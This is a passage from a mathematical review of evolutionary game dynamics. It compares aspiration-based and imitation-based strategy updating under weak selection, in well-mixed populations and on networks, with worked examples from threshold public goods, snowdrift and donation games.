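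With payoffs switched on, the balance between moves up and moves down still fixes the share of time ψ_j that the population spends with j A-players:

ψ_j / ψ_(j−1) = (N − j + 1)/j × g(β(e − π_B(j − 1))) / g(β(e − π_A(j)))

Here π_A(j) is an A-player's payoff when j players use A, and π_B(j − 1) is a B-player's payoff when j − 1 players use A. Multiplying these ratios and scaling the products to sum to 1 gives the exact distribution for any β. The distribution depends on the curve only through ratios of its values, so, as with imitation, multiplying the curve by a constant changes the speed of the process but not the distribution.

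The two payoffs in the quotient belong to neighbouring states. An A-player in a population with j A-players and a B-player in one with j − 1 both face j − 1 A-players among the other N − 1 players, so the quotient compares what A and B earn against the same co-players. An imitator instead compares payoffs earned against slightly different co-players.

### The first-order abundance

Du and colleagues derive their result by expanding the whole distribution in β and summing over all states. Zhou and colleagues use a shorter method for very large populations, finding where the flow from B to A equals the flow from A to B. The shorter method also works in a population of any size if we follow one player through time.

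Let p be the share of time this player spends using A. In the long run the player switches from B to A as often as from A to B, so

(1 − p) × average of g(β(e − π_B)) = p × average of g(β(e − π_A))

For small β, we can replace g by its tangent, g(0) + g'(0)β(e − payoff). The slope term already contains a factor β, so in that term it is enough to know the payoffs at β = 0, where all the other players in effect toss coins. Let P_A and P_B be the average payoffs of A and B in a group of coin-tossers. Writing p as 1/2 + δ and keeping only first-order terms leaves

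2δ × g(0) = ½ g'(0)β × [(e − P_B) − (e − P_A)]

The aspiration level cancels, and p = 1/2 + (Rβ/4)(P_A − P_B). This holds for every player, so it is also the average abundance. Among n − 1 coin-tossing co-players, exactly k use A with probability C(n−1, k)/2^(n−1), where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to pick k out of n − 1. Hence

average abundance of A ≈ 1/2 + (β/2^(n+1)) × g'(0)/g(0) × Σ C(n−1, k)(a_k − b_k)

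with the sum running from k = 0 to n − 1. Population size does not appear in it.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2, the sum is (1 − 2) + (3 − 4) = −2, so the formula gives 1/2 − β/8 for the Fermi function. In a population of two with e = 2.5, this matches the exact abundance of 0.4875 to four decimals at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the formula gives 0.375, slightly below the exact value of about 0.39.

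The aspiration level e drops out at first order in β because raising it increases the switching rate equally in both directions. If all players hoped for one more point, A-players would leave A more often and B-players would leave B more often, and in an evenly split population these extra switches cancel. They cancel separately for each player, so players can have different aspiration levels without changing the first-order result. At second order in β, the population is no longer evenly split, and e affects the result.

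The cancellation fails if players expect more from one strategy than from the other. Replacing e by e_A for A-players and e_B for B-players in the balance adds e_B − e_A to P_A − P_B, so the strategy from which people expect less gains. Kroumi (2020), in *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs*, found the same effect in a rule that mixes aspiration with imitation. A player there keeps a strategy with a probability that rises with the payoff minus the aspiration level, and otherwise copies someone else, with a preference for those who earn more. In a large population, selection favours a lone A-player if

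a + 2b + e_B > c + 2d + e_A

With a common aspiration level, this is the one-third rule. Kroumi thus obtains it from an update rule in which players never compare their payoffs with anyone else's.

The update function can affect the size of the advantage but not its sign, because it acts through R, which is positive for any increasing curve with a positive slope and intercept at zero. At the same β, the curve 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)) produces a deviation from one half 1.82 times as large as the Fermi function does, the same factor as for imitation.

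The aspiration formula is also related to the logit rule, under which players work out what each of their options would earn. A logit player with selection intensity β uses A for a share 1/2 + (β/4)(P_A − P_B) of the time, to first order in β. An aspiring player with the Fermi function has the same first-order share at twice the selection intensity. The player doesn't need to know the payoff of the other strategy, because they try both over time and stay a little longer with the one that earns more.

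### Two conditions that agree for pairs and disagree for groups

Under aspiration, A is more abundant than B if

Σ C(n−1, k)(a_k − b_k) > 0

Under imitation, with a small probability that players choose a strategy at random, the condition in a large population is

Σ (a_k − b_k) > 0

Both sums add up the payoff advantage of A in a group with k other A-players, over every possible k. Aspiration weights each k by its probability if every co-player chose a strategy by a fair coin toss, so evenly mixed groups count most, whereas imitation weights every k equally.

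The equal weights come from summing the copying log-odds over all states. The sign of this sum determines which strategy takes over more easily. For small β, the sum is 2Rβ times the sum of the payoff gaps, with each state counted once. If the share of A-players is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a random group is equally likely to contain any number of A-players.

Δ(x) is the payoff of A minus the payoff of B when a share x of a large population uses A. Aspiration favours A if Δ(1/2) is positive, while imitation favours A if the average of Δ(x) over all x is positive. In two-player games, Δ(x) is linear, so its average equals Δ(1/2) and both conditions reduce to a + b > c + d. In games with larger groups, Δ(x) can be curved, and its average can differ in sign from Δ(1/2). If random choices are more frequent, an imitating population spends more time near an even split, so its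 condition moves towards the one for aspiration.

Even for two players, the aspiration and imitation conditions agree exactly only in a large population. *The Cooperation Ceiling* quotes a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2) as the condition for imitation and many other processes in a population of N. The condition for aspiration is a + b > c + d for every N, because it compares A and B against the same co-players. With a = 5, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 3.9, aspiration favours A for every N, but imitation favours A only when N is above 22.

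### The threshold public goods game

The clearest disagreement comes from a game in which a group needs a minimum number of contributors. Du and colleagues study a version where ten players each start with 1 point. Contributors (A) put in their point and the others (B) keep theirs. If at least m players contribute, the pot is multiplied by r and shared equally among all ten, and B-players also keep their own point. If fewer than m contribute, everyone ends up with nothing, even the B-players.

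Take m = 7 and r = 2. Whether contributing pays depends on how many of the nine others do it.

| Other contributors, k | Gain from contributing, a_k − b_k | Number of such groups, C(9, k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 382 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 84 |
| 7 | −0.8 | 36 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 9 |
| 9 | −0.8 | 1 |

With five or fewer other contributors, the project fails either way. With six, the player's contribution makes it succeed and returns 7 × 2/10 = 1.4 points instead of nothing. With seven or more, the project succeeds anyway, and contributing returns only 0.2 of the point contributed.

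The aspiration sum is 84 × 1.4 − 46 × 0.8 = +80.8, so aspiration favours contributing. The imitation sum is 1.4 − 3 × 0.8 = −1, so imitation favours keeping the point. No update function with a positive R can reverse either result. At β = 0.1, an aspiring population contributes 50.2% of the time with the Fermi function and 50.4% with either the curve of the reluctant players or the error-function curve. The choice of curve matters little here because the whole effect is small.

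In a large population, contributors earn more than non-contributors as long as fewer than about 70% of players contribute. Above that share they earn less, and the gap reaches 0.8 points when nearly everyone contributes. When players update by aspiration, the share of contributors stays near one half, where contributors earn 0.16 points more on average. The condition for imitation gives states with 90% contributors the same weight as evenly mixed ones, and over all states contributors earn 0.1 points less on average.

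The two rules also differ in how strongly they respond to the same β. With N = 100, the payoff gaps in this game add up to −12. Under Fermi imitation with very rare random choices, the population therefore spends a share 1/(1 + exp(12β)) of its time with everyone contributing, which is 47% at β = 0.01. The aspiration formula gives 50.02% at the same β. Under aspiration, each player keeps choosing almost at random, so small biases do not add up as they do when one strategy takes over the population, and the result does not depend on N. Selection that is weak under aspiration can therefore be strong under imitation at the same β.

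Contributing does better under aspiration when the threshold is high. For imitation in a large population, r has to exceed n − m. Du and colleagues derive the corresponding limit for aspiration, which for a group of ten gives these values:

| Threshold m | Aspiration favours contributing if r exceeds | Imitation favours contributing if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.65 | 8 |
| 3 | 8.12 | 7 |
| 4 | 5.32 | 6 |
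| 5 | 2.89 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 1 |

The order reverses between thresholds of 3 and 4. With a threshold of 3 and r = 8, the aspiration sum is −6.8 and the imitation sum is +1, so the rules again favour opposite strategies, but now imitation favours contributing. If the others choose by coin toss, a player is rarely decisive at this threshold, because usually four or five of the others already contribute. The probability of being decisive is 36/512, or 7%, compared with 10% under equal weights. With a threshold of 7, it is 16%.

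Du and colleagues also analyse the snowdrift game for groups, where cooperation needs a much larger benefit under aspiration than under imitation. Every member of the group gets a benefit if at least one of them cooperates, and the cooperators split the cost. A player can gain by cooperating only if no one else in the group does. In a group of ten, this case has a probability of 1/10 under the equal weights of imitation, but 1/512 under the coin tosses of aspiration. Imitation therefore favours cooperation in a large population if the benefit is more than 2.93 times the cost, while aspiration requires more than 102.3 times.

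Their simulations of this game are a good test of the abundance formula. With a group size of ten, a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 1, the sum is −100.8, and the formula predicts an abundance of 0.4975 at β = 0.1. The simulated abundances for populations of 50, 100, 200 and 1,000 lie between 0.4972 and 0.4977, with no trend in N. At β = 1, the formula predicts 0.475 and the simulations give 0.470.

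In the linear public goods game, which has no threshold, contributing changes a player's payoff by r/n − 1 points whatever the others do. Because this change is constant, its sign is the same under any weights, so in a large population both imitation and aspiration favour free-riding whenever r is below n. The two rules can differ when the group is the whole population. If r exceeds N, each point a player contributes returns more than a point to that player, so aspiration favours contributing. But a free-rider still earns exactly one contribution more than a contributor, because both receive the same share of the pot. Imitation depends only on this difference, so it still favours free-riding.

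*The Cooperation Ceiling* proves that imitation cannot lift the average abundance of cooperators above one half in any game where every defector gets a higher payoff than every cooperator in every mixed state. The proof covers both Fermi imitation and the Moran process, and works by comparing them with neutral drift. In each state, payoffs make gaining a cooperator less likely than under drift and losing one more likely, so the whole long-run distribution shifts towards defection.

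The same work includes exact calculations for public goods games with two to eight players who contribute different amounts. Fermi imitation did not lead to a majority of cooperators in any of its 28,000 parameter settings. Aspiration did in 90% of the settings with r above N and in none with r below N. The other 10% are probably the settings with β = 0, one of the ten β values used, where the abundance is exactly one half. Since β went up to 2, the result supports the sign condition well beyond small β. In simulations with up to 100 players at β = 2, the abundance of cooperators under aspiration stayed just above one half, but moved closer to it as the population grew.

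### Populations in which players have different curves

So far all players have used the same update function. People probably differ in how readily they change their minds, and Zhou and colleagues ask what happens if a share z_1 of the population uses one curve and the remaining share z_2 another. Under weak selection the answer follows from the balance for a single player. A player's share of time with A depends on the player's own ratio R and on P_A − P_B, which is the same for everyone. Averaging over the population gives

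average abundance of A ≈ 1/2 + (β/2^(n+1)) × (z_1R_1 + z_2R_2) × Σ C(n−1, k)(a_k − b_k)

The abundance in the mixed population is the weighted average of the abundances in two populations that each use a single curve. Zhou and colleagues call this property additivity. A population with equal numbers of Fermi players (ratio 0.5) and reluctant players (ratio 0.909) behaves like one in which everybody has a ratio of 0.705. The sign condition does not change, since a weighted average of positive ratios is positive.

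They tested the formula in a three-player game with a_1 = 2, a_2 = 1, b_0 = 4 and b_1 = b_2 = 1, and varied a_0. The aspiration sum is then a_0 − 2, so A should be more abundant than B when a_0 exceeds 2. Imitation would require a_0 above 3, so the two rules already give different conditions in groups of three. They simulated 500 players with e = 2.5 and β = 0.01. In different mixtures, 20%, 50% or 80% of the players used the Fermi function, and the rest used either 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)) or the error-function curve. For every mixture, the simulated abundances crossed one half at a_0 = 2 and lay on the predicted lines. The effects are so small that at a_0 = 3, with half the players reluctant, the predicted abundance of A is only 50.04%. To measure this, they averaged 100 runs, each over 30 million steps after a warm-up of 10 million.

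Zhou and colleagues used simulations to test stronger selection, where the derivation no longer applies. They simulated 576 players in a linear public goods game with groups of five, a cost of 1, an aspiration level of 1 and multipliers between 1.5 and 4.5. Some players used the Fermi function and the rest used the error-function curve. For values of β from 0.01 to 9, they compared the share of cooperators in the mixed population with the weighted average from the two single-curve populations. The difference stayed below 0.02, and below 0.002 when β was less than 1. It was largest with equal numbers of both kinds of players and β between 4 and 5, and it grew with the multiplier.

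To explain this accuracy, they expanded the error of the weighted average in powers of β. For games in general, the error starts at second order:

error ≈ −(β²/16) × z_1z_2 × (R_1 − R_2)² × Δ(1/2) × Δ'(1/2)

Here Δ'(1/2) is the rate at which the payoff gap changes as A becomes more common. The formula describes a feedback in which players with a high ratio move the population further from one half, which changes the payoff gap for everybody, including players with a low ratio. In separate single-curve populations, the two kinds of players would respond to different gaps. If the gap is the same for every mix of strategies, there is no feedback and the second-order error is zero.

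The linear public goods game has this property, because the gain from contributing does not depend on what others do. An error remains because the payoffs themselves do depend on others. More contributors mean higher payoffs for all, so players are more satisfied and are at a different point on their update functions, where the curves respond differently. The population's shift away from one half is of order β, and the effect of satisfaction on the balance is of order β², which together give an error of order β³. The coefficient of β³ contains the difference between the two ratios multiplied by the difference between the two curves' values of g''(0)/g(0) − R². For r = 1.5 and equal numbers of Fermi and error-function players, the error at β = 0.1 is about six millionths.

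The public goods game is thus a favourable case, and the bound of 0.02 may not hold in games where the payoff gap varies. For small β, the general formula still predicts small errors. In the threshold game with m = 7 and r = 2, a population with equal numbers of Fermi and reluctant players would deviate from the weighted average by about 0.0002β².

The practical benefit is simpler computation. An exact treatment of a mixed population must track how many players of each type use A, which adds a dimension for each additional curve, while each single-curve population needs only one dimension.

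### When satisfaction picks the strategy

In all the models above, dissatisfaction makes a player leave the current strategy, whichever it is. Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate*, point out that this is only one of many ways to use an aspiration level. A deterministic rule has to specify the next strategy for a satisfied cooperator, a dissatisfied cooperator, a satisfied defector and a dissatisfied defector. With two choices for each, there are 16 such rules.

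Lim and Wittek narrow these rules down with two requirements. First, a player should choose differently when satisfied than when dissatisfied, which leaves four rules. Second, a satisfied player should defect, since cooperation is costly and a satisfied cooperator can expect to stay satisfied after dropping it. The only rule that meets both is to defect if satisfied and cooperate if not. Lim and Wittek compare this with animals that choose between safe and risky food sources according to whether they have met their needs, regardless of what they did before. They also note that people who fall short sometimes try harder at what they are already doing, which the usual aspiration rule does not allow for.

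To make the rule gradual, they let a defector switch with probability g(β(e − π)), as before, and a cooperator with probability g(β(π − e)). The only change is a reversed sign for cooperators. Their game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost ρ, between 0 and 1, to give the other player 1 point. With the Fermi function, the average abundance of cooperation is

1/2 + (2e + ρ − 1)β/8

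for their rule, compared with 1/2 − ρβ/8 for the usual one. The balance for a single player shows where the difference comes from. Reversing the sign for cooperators turns (e − P_B) − (e − P_A) into (e − P_B) + (e − P_A), so the aspiration level no longer cancels but counts twice, and the payoffs of the two strategies add up where they used to be subtracted.

Cooperation is then more abundant than defection if e is above (1 − ρ)/2, the average payoff when players choose between the two strategies at random with equal probability. With ρ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.45, and Lim and Wittek found numerically that it still holds at β = 100. Cooperation becomes more common as its cost rises, because a higher cost leaves more players dissatisfied. If no one can reach the aspiration level, nearly everyone cooperates under strong selection, whereas under the usual rule players switch back and forth.

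This promotion of cooperation is partly built into the rule. The usual aspiration rule treats the two strategies alike, but Lim and Wittek's rule gives cooperation a special role, and a cooperator who earns more becomes more likely to stop cooperating. *The Cooperation Ceiling* compares self-evaluation with imitation only for rules that treat the strategies alike and make switching less likely as payoff rises, so its comparison does not cover this rule. Adding the same amount to all payoffs also makes cooperation rarer under Lim and Wittek's rule, whereas it leaves the first-order abundance unchanged under the usual one.

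Without the second requirement, that satisfied players defect, the opposite rule is possible. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Population Games With an Aspiration-Based Learning Rule*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose "Satisfied-Cooperate, Unsatisfied-Defect", under which players prefer to cooperate when their income satisfies them and to defect when it does not. They derive the condition under which cooperation is more abundant than defection under weak selection. They find that this condition is the same in finite and infinite well-mixed populations and in structured ones, whether or not cooperators and defectors have the same aspiration level.

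If the switching probabilities mirror those of Lim and Wittek, the balance for a single player gives cooperation an abundance of 1/2 + (Rβ/4)(P_A + P_B − e_A − e_B), where A is cooperation. Cooperation is then more common when aspiration levels are low. Wang and colleagues report that their rule promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma more effectively than alternative aspiration rules. But by this formula, with a common aspiration level e and the payoffs of the game above, their rule yields more cooperation than "Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate" only if e is below (1 − ρ)/2, and less if e is above it.

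## Networks under weak selection: when structure and update function matter

On a network, unlike in a well-mixed population, players play only with their neighbours, and imitators copy only their neighbours. A player's degree, k, is its number of neighbours, and a network is regular if every player has the same degree. Links can be weighted by how often two players meet, and a player's payoff is then the weighted average of its payoffs against each neighbour.

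Under weak selection, an update function shared by all players does not affect which strategy selection favours on a network. When players imitate others, the favoured strategy depends on the network and on exactly how they copy, but the network makes no difference when players update by aspiration.

### One number for network and update rule

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that for games with two players and two strategies a single number, the structure coefficient σ, settles which strategy wins. Under weak selection, A is more abundant than B if

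σa + b > c + σd

The value of σ can depend on the network, the update rule, the population size and how often players choose a strategy at random, but not on the payoffs. The theorem requires that switching probabilities change smoothly with β near zero, that the rule treats the two strategies alike except for their payoffs, and that A does at least as well as B in a game that pays 1 to an A-player who meets a B-player and 0 to everyone else.

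The proof mostly relies on swapping the names of the two strategies. To first order in β, the abundance of A shifts by a weighted sum of the four payoffs, so A wins if k₁a + k₂b > k₃c + k₄d. Swapping the names exchanges a with d and b with c, so B wins if k₁d + k₂c > k₃b + k₄a. A wins when B loses, which means k₄a + k₃b > k₂c + k₁d. This must match the first condition, so k₁ = k₄ and k₂ = k₃. Then σ = k₁/k₂, and the condition about the 0–1 game ensures that dividing by k₂ does not reverse the inequality.

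Players receive the payoffs a and d when they meet others with the same strategy, so σ is the weight of these encounters relative to mixed ones. At σ = 1 the condition is a + b > c + d. In a coordination game, economists call the strategy that satisfies this condition risk-dominant.

In a donation game, a cooperator gives up 1 point to give the other player v points, so a = v − 1, b = −1, c = v and d = 0. The condition becomes v(σ − 1) > σ + 1. If σ is above 1, cooperation wins once v exceeds (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), and if σ is 1 or less, no benefit is large enough. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2 is a donation game with v = 2 in which each player starts with 2 points, so cooperation would need σ above 3. Since σ is the same for all games, solving the donation game on a network gives the condition for every other game there.

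### Why a shared curve cancels under imitation

Under pairwise comparison on a network, a randomly chosen player looks at a random neighbour and copies it with probability g(0) + g'(0)β × (payoff difference), to first order. The g(0) term produces neutral drift, in which players copy neighbours regardless of payoff. The g'(0) term adds a small bias towards the strategy with the higher payoff whenever the two players' strategies differ. Doubling g'(0) doubles this bias, while halving g(0) slows the drift, so different strategies coexist for twice as long and the bias acts in twice as many updates. The total effect is therefore proportional to Rβ, where R is the slope-to-intercept ratio, and the remaining factor depends only on the game and the network. Since R is positive, it can change the size of the effect but not its sign, and σ is the same for every g.

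Calculating σ requires knowing how often neighbours share a strategy. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, worked this out for every weighted network. Suppose a new strategy appears and players copy one another neutrally, with g(0) = 1. Let τ_n be the expected number of steps, from that point on, during which two players at the ends of a random walk of n links have different strategies. If we trace the two players' strategies back through the chain of copying, their lines of descent move like random walkers, and τ_n is the average time until they meet. A set of linear equations gives these times exactly.

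A pairwise comparer competes with neighbours, so in a donation game a cooperator has to earn more than the neighbours do on average. The cooperator pays the cost all the time, while a neighbour is spared it for τ_1 steps. The cooperator misses out on a neighbour's gift for τ_1 steps, and the neighbour misses out on gifts from players two links away for τ_2 steps. Cooperation wins if

−τ_1 + v(τ_2 − τ_1) > 0

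Tracing two neighbours back by one copying event takes one step and moves one line of descent a link further away. So τ_1 = τ_2 + 1 on any network where nobody plays against themselves. The condition becomes −τ_1 − v > 0, which no positive benefit can satisfy. In *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion for all weighted networks. The conclusion holds only for weak selection, because cooperators can survive on lattices at low noise, where selection is strong.

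The calculation also gives a lone cooperator's chance of taking over, if every player is equally likely to be the first cooperator:

1/N − (Rβ/N) × (τ_1 + v)

The structure coefficient is σ = (τ_1 − 1)/(τ_1 + 1). On a regular network of any degree, τ_1 = N − 1, so σ = (N − 2)/N. A ring, a square lattice with joined edges and a complete network (where everyone is linked to everyone) are therefore equivalent under pairwise comparison. The same is true of networks in which the weights of each player's links add up to the same total, which Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) call isothermal in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*.

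On irregular networks σ can be much lower. On a star, where every other node is linked only to a central hub, σ is (N − 2)/(2N − 2), or nearly 1/2 for large N. In a coordination game with b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, strategy A needs a payoff a above 11 to win on a large star, compared with 6 in a large well-mixed population.

The update function cancels only if random choices of strategy are very rare. Otherwise σ can depend on how frequent they are compared with copying, and therefore on g(0). Tarnita and colleagues simulated a ring of five players who copied by a different rule, death-birth updating, and chose at random in 20% of updates. They found σ = 1.27, compared with 1.4 when random choices are rare.

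### Choosing among all neighbours at once

Under death-birth updating, a randomly chosen player copies the strategy of a neighbour, chosen from all the neighbours with probability proportional to fitness. In biology, the player dies and the neighbours compete to fill the gap with offspring. Fitness is 1 + βπ for Allen and colleagues and exp(βπ) in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026), where π is the payoff. The two functions agree to first order in β, and the slope-to-height ratio of the fitness function cancels, as R does.

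The competitors for a vacant place are neighbours of the same player, so they are two links apart. A cooperator now has to earn more than players two links away, and the condition for the donation game is

−τ_2 + v(τ_3 − τ_1) > 0

On a regular network, τ_2 is N − 2 and τ_3 − τ_1 is N/k − 2, so cooperation wins if v exceeds (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). When N is much larger than k, this becomes v > k, a rule that Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2006. The rule can be derived with an approximation that, as *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* explains, assumes an infinite population, a regular network, and no triangles of mutually linked players. The exact formula shows that triangles make no difference on a regular network under weak selection.

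For 100 players, the structure coefficients are:

| Regular network | σ, pairwise comparison | σ, death-birth | Benefit v that cooperation needs under death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, k = 2 | 0.98 | 2.92 | 2.04 |
| k = 4 | 0.98 | 1.61 | 4.26 |
| k = 10 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 12.25 |
| k = 50 | 0.98 | 1 | none is enough |
| Complete, k = 99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | none is enough |

Pairwise comparison and death-birth updating both let players copy successful neighbours, and they have the same σ on the complete network. On a ring, pairwise comparison never supports cooperation, whereas death-birth updating supports it once the benefit is slightly more than twice the cost. Under pairwise comparison, cooperators help exactly the players they compete with. Under death-birth updating, they help the neighbour whose place may become vacant, and that neighbour's payoff does not affect whether it does. The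 Prisoner's Dilemma with v = 2 falls just short of the death-birth threshold on a ring of any size.

Under death-birth updating, irregular networks differ widely in whether they support cooperation. Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players and found that 71% support cooperation if the benefit is high enough. A star does not support it at any benefit, but two large stars joined at their hubs do once v exceeds 2.5. Networks with the same list of degrees can have different thresholds. Cooperation does best where players have one strong tie each, because a partner who receives help is then likely to return it. Although the formula is exact only for weak selection, it agreed closely with simulations in which cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%.

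Recent work shows that these results are sensitive to the copying procedure. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (2025) reports that an intrinsic death rate turns star networks from amplifiers of natural selection into suppressors. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) keeps death-birth updating but makes a player's fitness depend on the neighbours' average payoff as well as the player's own. The neighbours' average has a weight λ, which is positive for players who align with their neighbours and negative for those who set themselves apart.

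If all players have the same λ > −1, the method of Allen and colleagues gives the threshold v > (k + λ)/(1 + λ) for large regular networks without triangles. For k = 4, v must exceed 3 at λ = 0.5 and 7 at λ = −0.5, compared with 4 at λ = 0, where players ignore their neighbours' payoffs.

### Aspiration: neighbours who toss coins

Players who use aspiration updating don't copy one another, so at β = 0 they switch strategies at random and independently, even on a network. Zhou and colleagues base their proof on this independence. In the long run, any two players both use A a quarter of the time, whether or not they are linked. Under neutral imitation, by contrast, neighbours often share a strategy because one has copied the other.

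An aspiring player therefore meets A and B equally often, whatever the number of neighbours and the weights of the links. The average payoff is (a + b)/2 while the player uses A and (c + d)/2 while the player uses B. If the first is larger, the player is more satisfied with A and leaves it less often. This is true of every player, so A is more abundant than B if

a + b > c + d

The structure coefficient σ equals 1 on every weighted network and for every population size. An earlier result covered only unweighted regular networks.

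The size of the effect is also the same as in a well-mixed population. Zhou and colleagues derive it by working through all 2^N states of the population, but the balance for a single player is enough, since it needs only the payoffs at β = 0:

average abundance of A ≈ 1/2 + (β/8) × (average R) × (a + b − c − d)

The result requires that nobody plays against themselves. If players played a share s of their games against themselves, they would meet their own strategy more than half the time, and σ would be (1 + s)/(1 − s).

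Zhou and colleagues tested the condition in simulations of 1,000 players with an average of six neighbours, an aspiration level of 2 and β = 0.01. They set b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1 and varied a, so A should win when a exceeds 6. They used random networks, regular networks and scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbours. The link weights were all 1, drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, or drawn from a distribution with a few very strong links. For each value of a, they averaged 200 runs, each lasting 10 million steps after a warm-up of the same length. In all nine combinations of network and weight distribution, the abundance of A crossed one half at a = 6.

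With the Fermi function, the formula gives an abundance of only 50.1% at a = 8. On the regular network, death-birth updating would favour A above a = 4.58 and pairwise comparison above a = 6.01. At this population size, aspiration and pairwise comparison therefore cannot be distinguished by their thresholds on a regular network, but they might be on a network with strong hubs.

The condition also holds if players add up their payoffs instead of averaging them. A player with ten neighbours then responds ten times as strongly as a player with one, but in the same direction.

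### Why personal aspiration levels drop out

As in a well-mixed population, players can have different aspiration levels without changing the condition. Wu and Zhou (2018) proved this in *Individualised aspiration dynamics* for games in groups of n on a regular network, where each player plays one game with all n − 1 neighbours and has their own aspiration level e_i and curve g_i.

Their first lemma says that, under weak selection, the condition for A to win is a linear inequality

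Σ α_k a_k + Σ ω_k b_k + Σ φ_i e_i > 0

where the constants α_k, ω_k and φ_i do not depend on the payoffs or on the aspiration levels. According to the second lemma, both strategies have an abundance of exactly one half if all payoffs in the game are equal. This is true for any β, any aspiration levels and any curves, because a player then has the same reason to leave A as to leave B.

When all payoffs are zero, only the sum of the φ_i e_i remains in the inequality. Neither A nor B wins in this case, so the sum must be zero for every set of aspiration levels. Setting one player's level to 1 and all others to 0 shows that this player's φ is zero. The same holds for every player, so the aspiration levels disappear from the condition.

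Swapping the names of the strategies, as in the proof for σ, pairs up the remaining constants:

Σ σ_k (a_k − b_(n−1−k)) > 0

Because the σ_k do not depend on aspiration levels, we can calculate them by assuming that everybody has the same level. If everybody also has the same curve, σ_k is C(n−1, k), the same weight as in a well-mixed population.

Wu and Zhou estimated these constants from simulations of three-player games, for which the theory predicts 1, 2 and 1. They used a well-mixed population and a ring, each with 100 players and β = 0.05, and drew three sets of aspiration levels at random between 0 and 1. The six estimates ranged from 0.96 to 1.02 for the first constant, from 1.95 to 2.05 for the second and from 0.97 to 1.04 for the third. They also simulated 1,000 players on regular, random and scale-free networks at β = 0.005. The aspiration levels were either all equal to 2, evenly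 spread between 0 and 5, clustered around two values, or mostly low with a few very high ones. The payoff at which A overtook B was close to the predicted value in every case.

How small β has to be does depend on the aspiration levels. Wu and Zhou require it to be much smaller than

g'(0) / |g''(0)| ÷ (largest aspiration level + largest payoff)

For the reluctant players' curve, 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)), the ratio g'(0)/g''(0) is 11/9, so with aspiration levels up to 5 and payoffs up to 4, β has to be well below 0.14 for the weak-selection approximation to hold. The Fermi function has no curvature at zero, so its limit on β comes from higher-order terms.

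Under strong selection, personal aspiration levels can decide the outcome. In an example by Wu and Zhou, some players have such low aspirations that they are always satisfied and never switch. Others have such high aspirations that they always switch, so they use each strategy half the time. The strategy that more of the satisfied players started with then wins.

### Players with different curves on every network of six

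Wu and Zhou's theorem leaves open whether personal curves, as opposed to personal aspiration levels, could change the condition. Zhou and colleagues settled this for games between two players: the additivity found in well-mixed populations extends to networks, so the condition stays the same. For imitation they examined all 112 connected networks of six players. In each network, they either gave everybody the Fermi function or gave each player a different one of these six curves:

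| Curve | Intercept g(0) | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + exp(−u)) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1 + erf(u))/2 | 0.5 | 1.128 |
| (1 + tanh(u))/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/(1 + exp(−u/2)) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)) | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 10/(10 + exp(−u)) | 0.909 | 0.091 |

With b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1 again, the calculated value of a above which A wins did not change under aspiration when players had different curves. Under pairwise comparison, it shifted by amounts that differed between networks. It shifted even when five players used the Fermi function and only one used a different curve.

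The main reason is that players with different intercepts copy at different rates even when payoffs do not matter. Reluctant players rarely copy others, but others copy them as often as before, so their strategies last longer and spread further. In a star of six players who all use the Fermi function, the hub's initial strategy takes over the whole network half the time under neutral drift. If only the hub switches to the reluctant curve 1/(1 + 10 exp(−u)), this rises to 85%, and if it switches to the eager curve 10/(10 + exp(−u)), it falls to 35%.

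These different histories change how often linked players share a strategy, which changes σ. Calculating the meeting times with unequal copying rates gives a threshold for a of 13.5 on the star when every player uses the Fermi function, 12.9 when the hub is reluctant and 13.9 when it is eager. Differences in slope alone can also shift the threshold, because payoffs then have more influence in some parts of the network than in others.

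The complete network is an exception, with a threshold of 8.5 for any mixture of curves. In a donation game on this network, every defector earns v/5 + 1 points more than any cooperator. Every comparison between the two therefore favors defection equally, and it makes no difference who copies more often. The donation game determines σ, so σ remains 2/3 and the mixture doesn't change the threshold in other games either.

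Aspiration-driven players with different intercepts also switch at different rates. But a player who switches slowly is as slow to leave A as to leave B, so they still spend half the time with each strategy and do not influence their neighbours' strategies.

### Aspirations that depend on the strategy in use

All of this assumes that players have the same aspiration level whichever strategy they are using. In a well-mixed population, the strategy from which people expect less gains, and Zhou and colleagues show that the same is true on every weighted network. If A-players hope for e_A and B-players for e_B, the condition for A to win becomes

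a + b > c + d − 2(e_B − e_A)

The network still has no influence, and neither does the update function. In a donation game, a + b is 2 points less than c + d when cooperating costs 1 point, so cooperation wins if people's expectations are more than 1 point higher when they defect than when they cooperate. In general, the difference in expectations has to exceed the cost of cooperating, and the benefit to the other player does not matter.

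This independence from the network relies on players averaging their payoffs. If they add them up, a player with many neighbours has more to gain or lose from the game, but the difference between e_A and e_B stays the same. With a shared curve, the balance for a single player then leads to

a + b > c + d − 2(e_B − e_A)/k̄

where k̄ is the average degree. So when expectations favour cooperation, they do so most effectively on networks where people have few neighbours.

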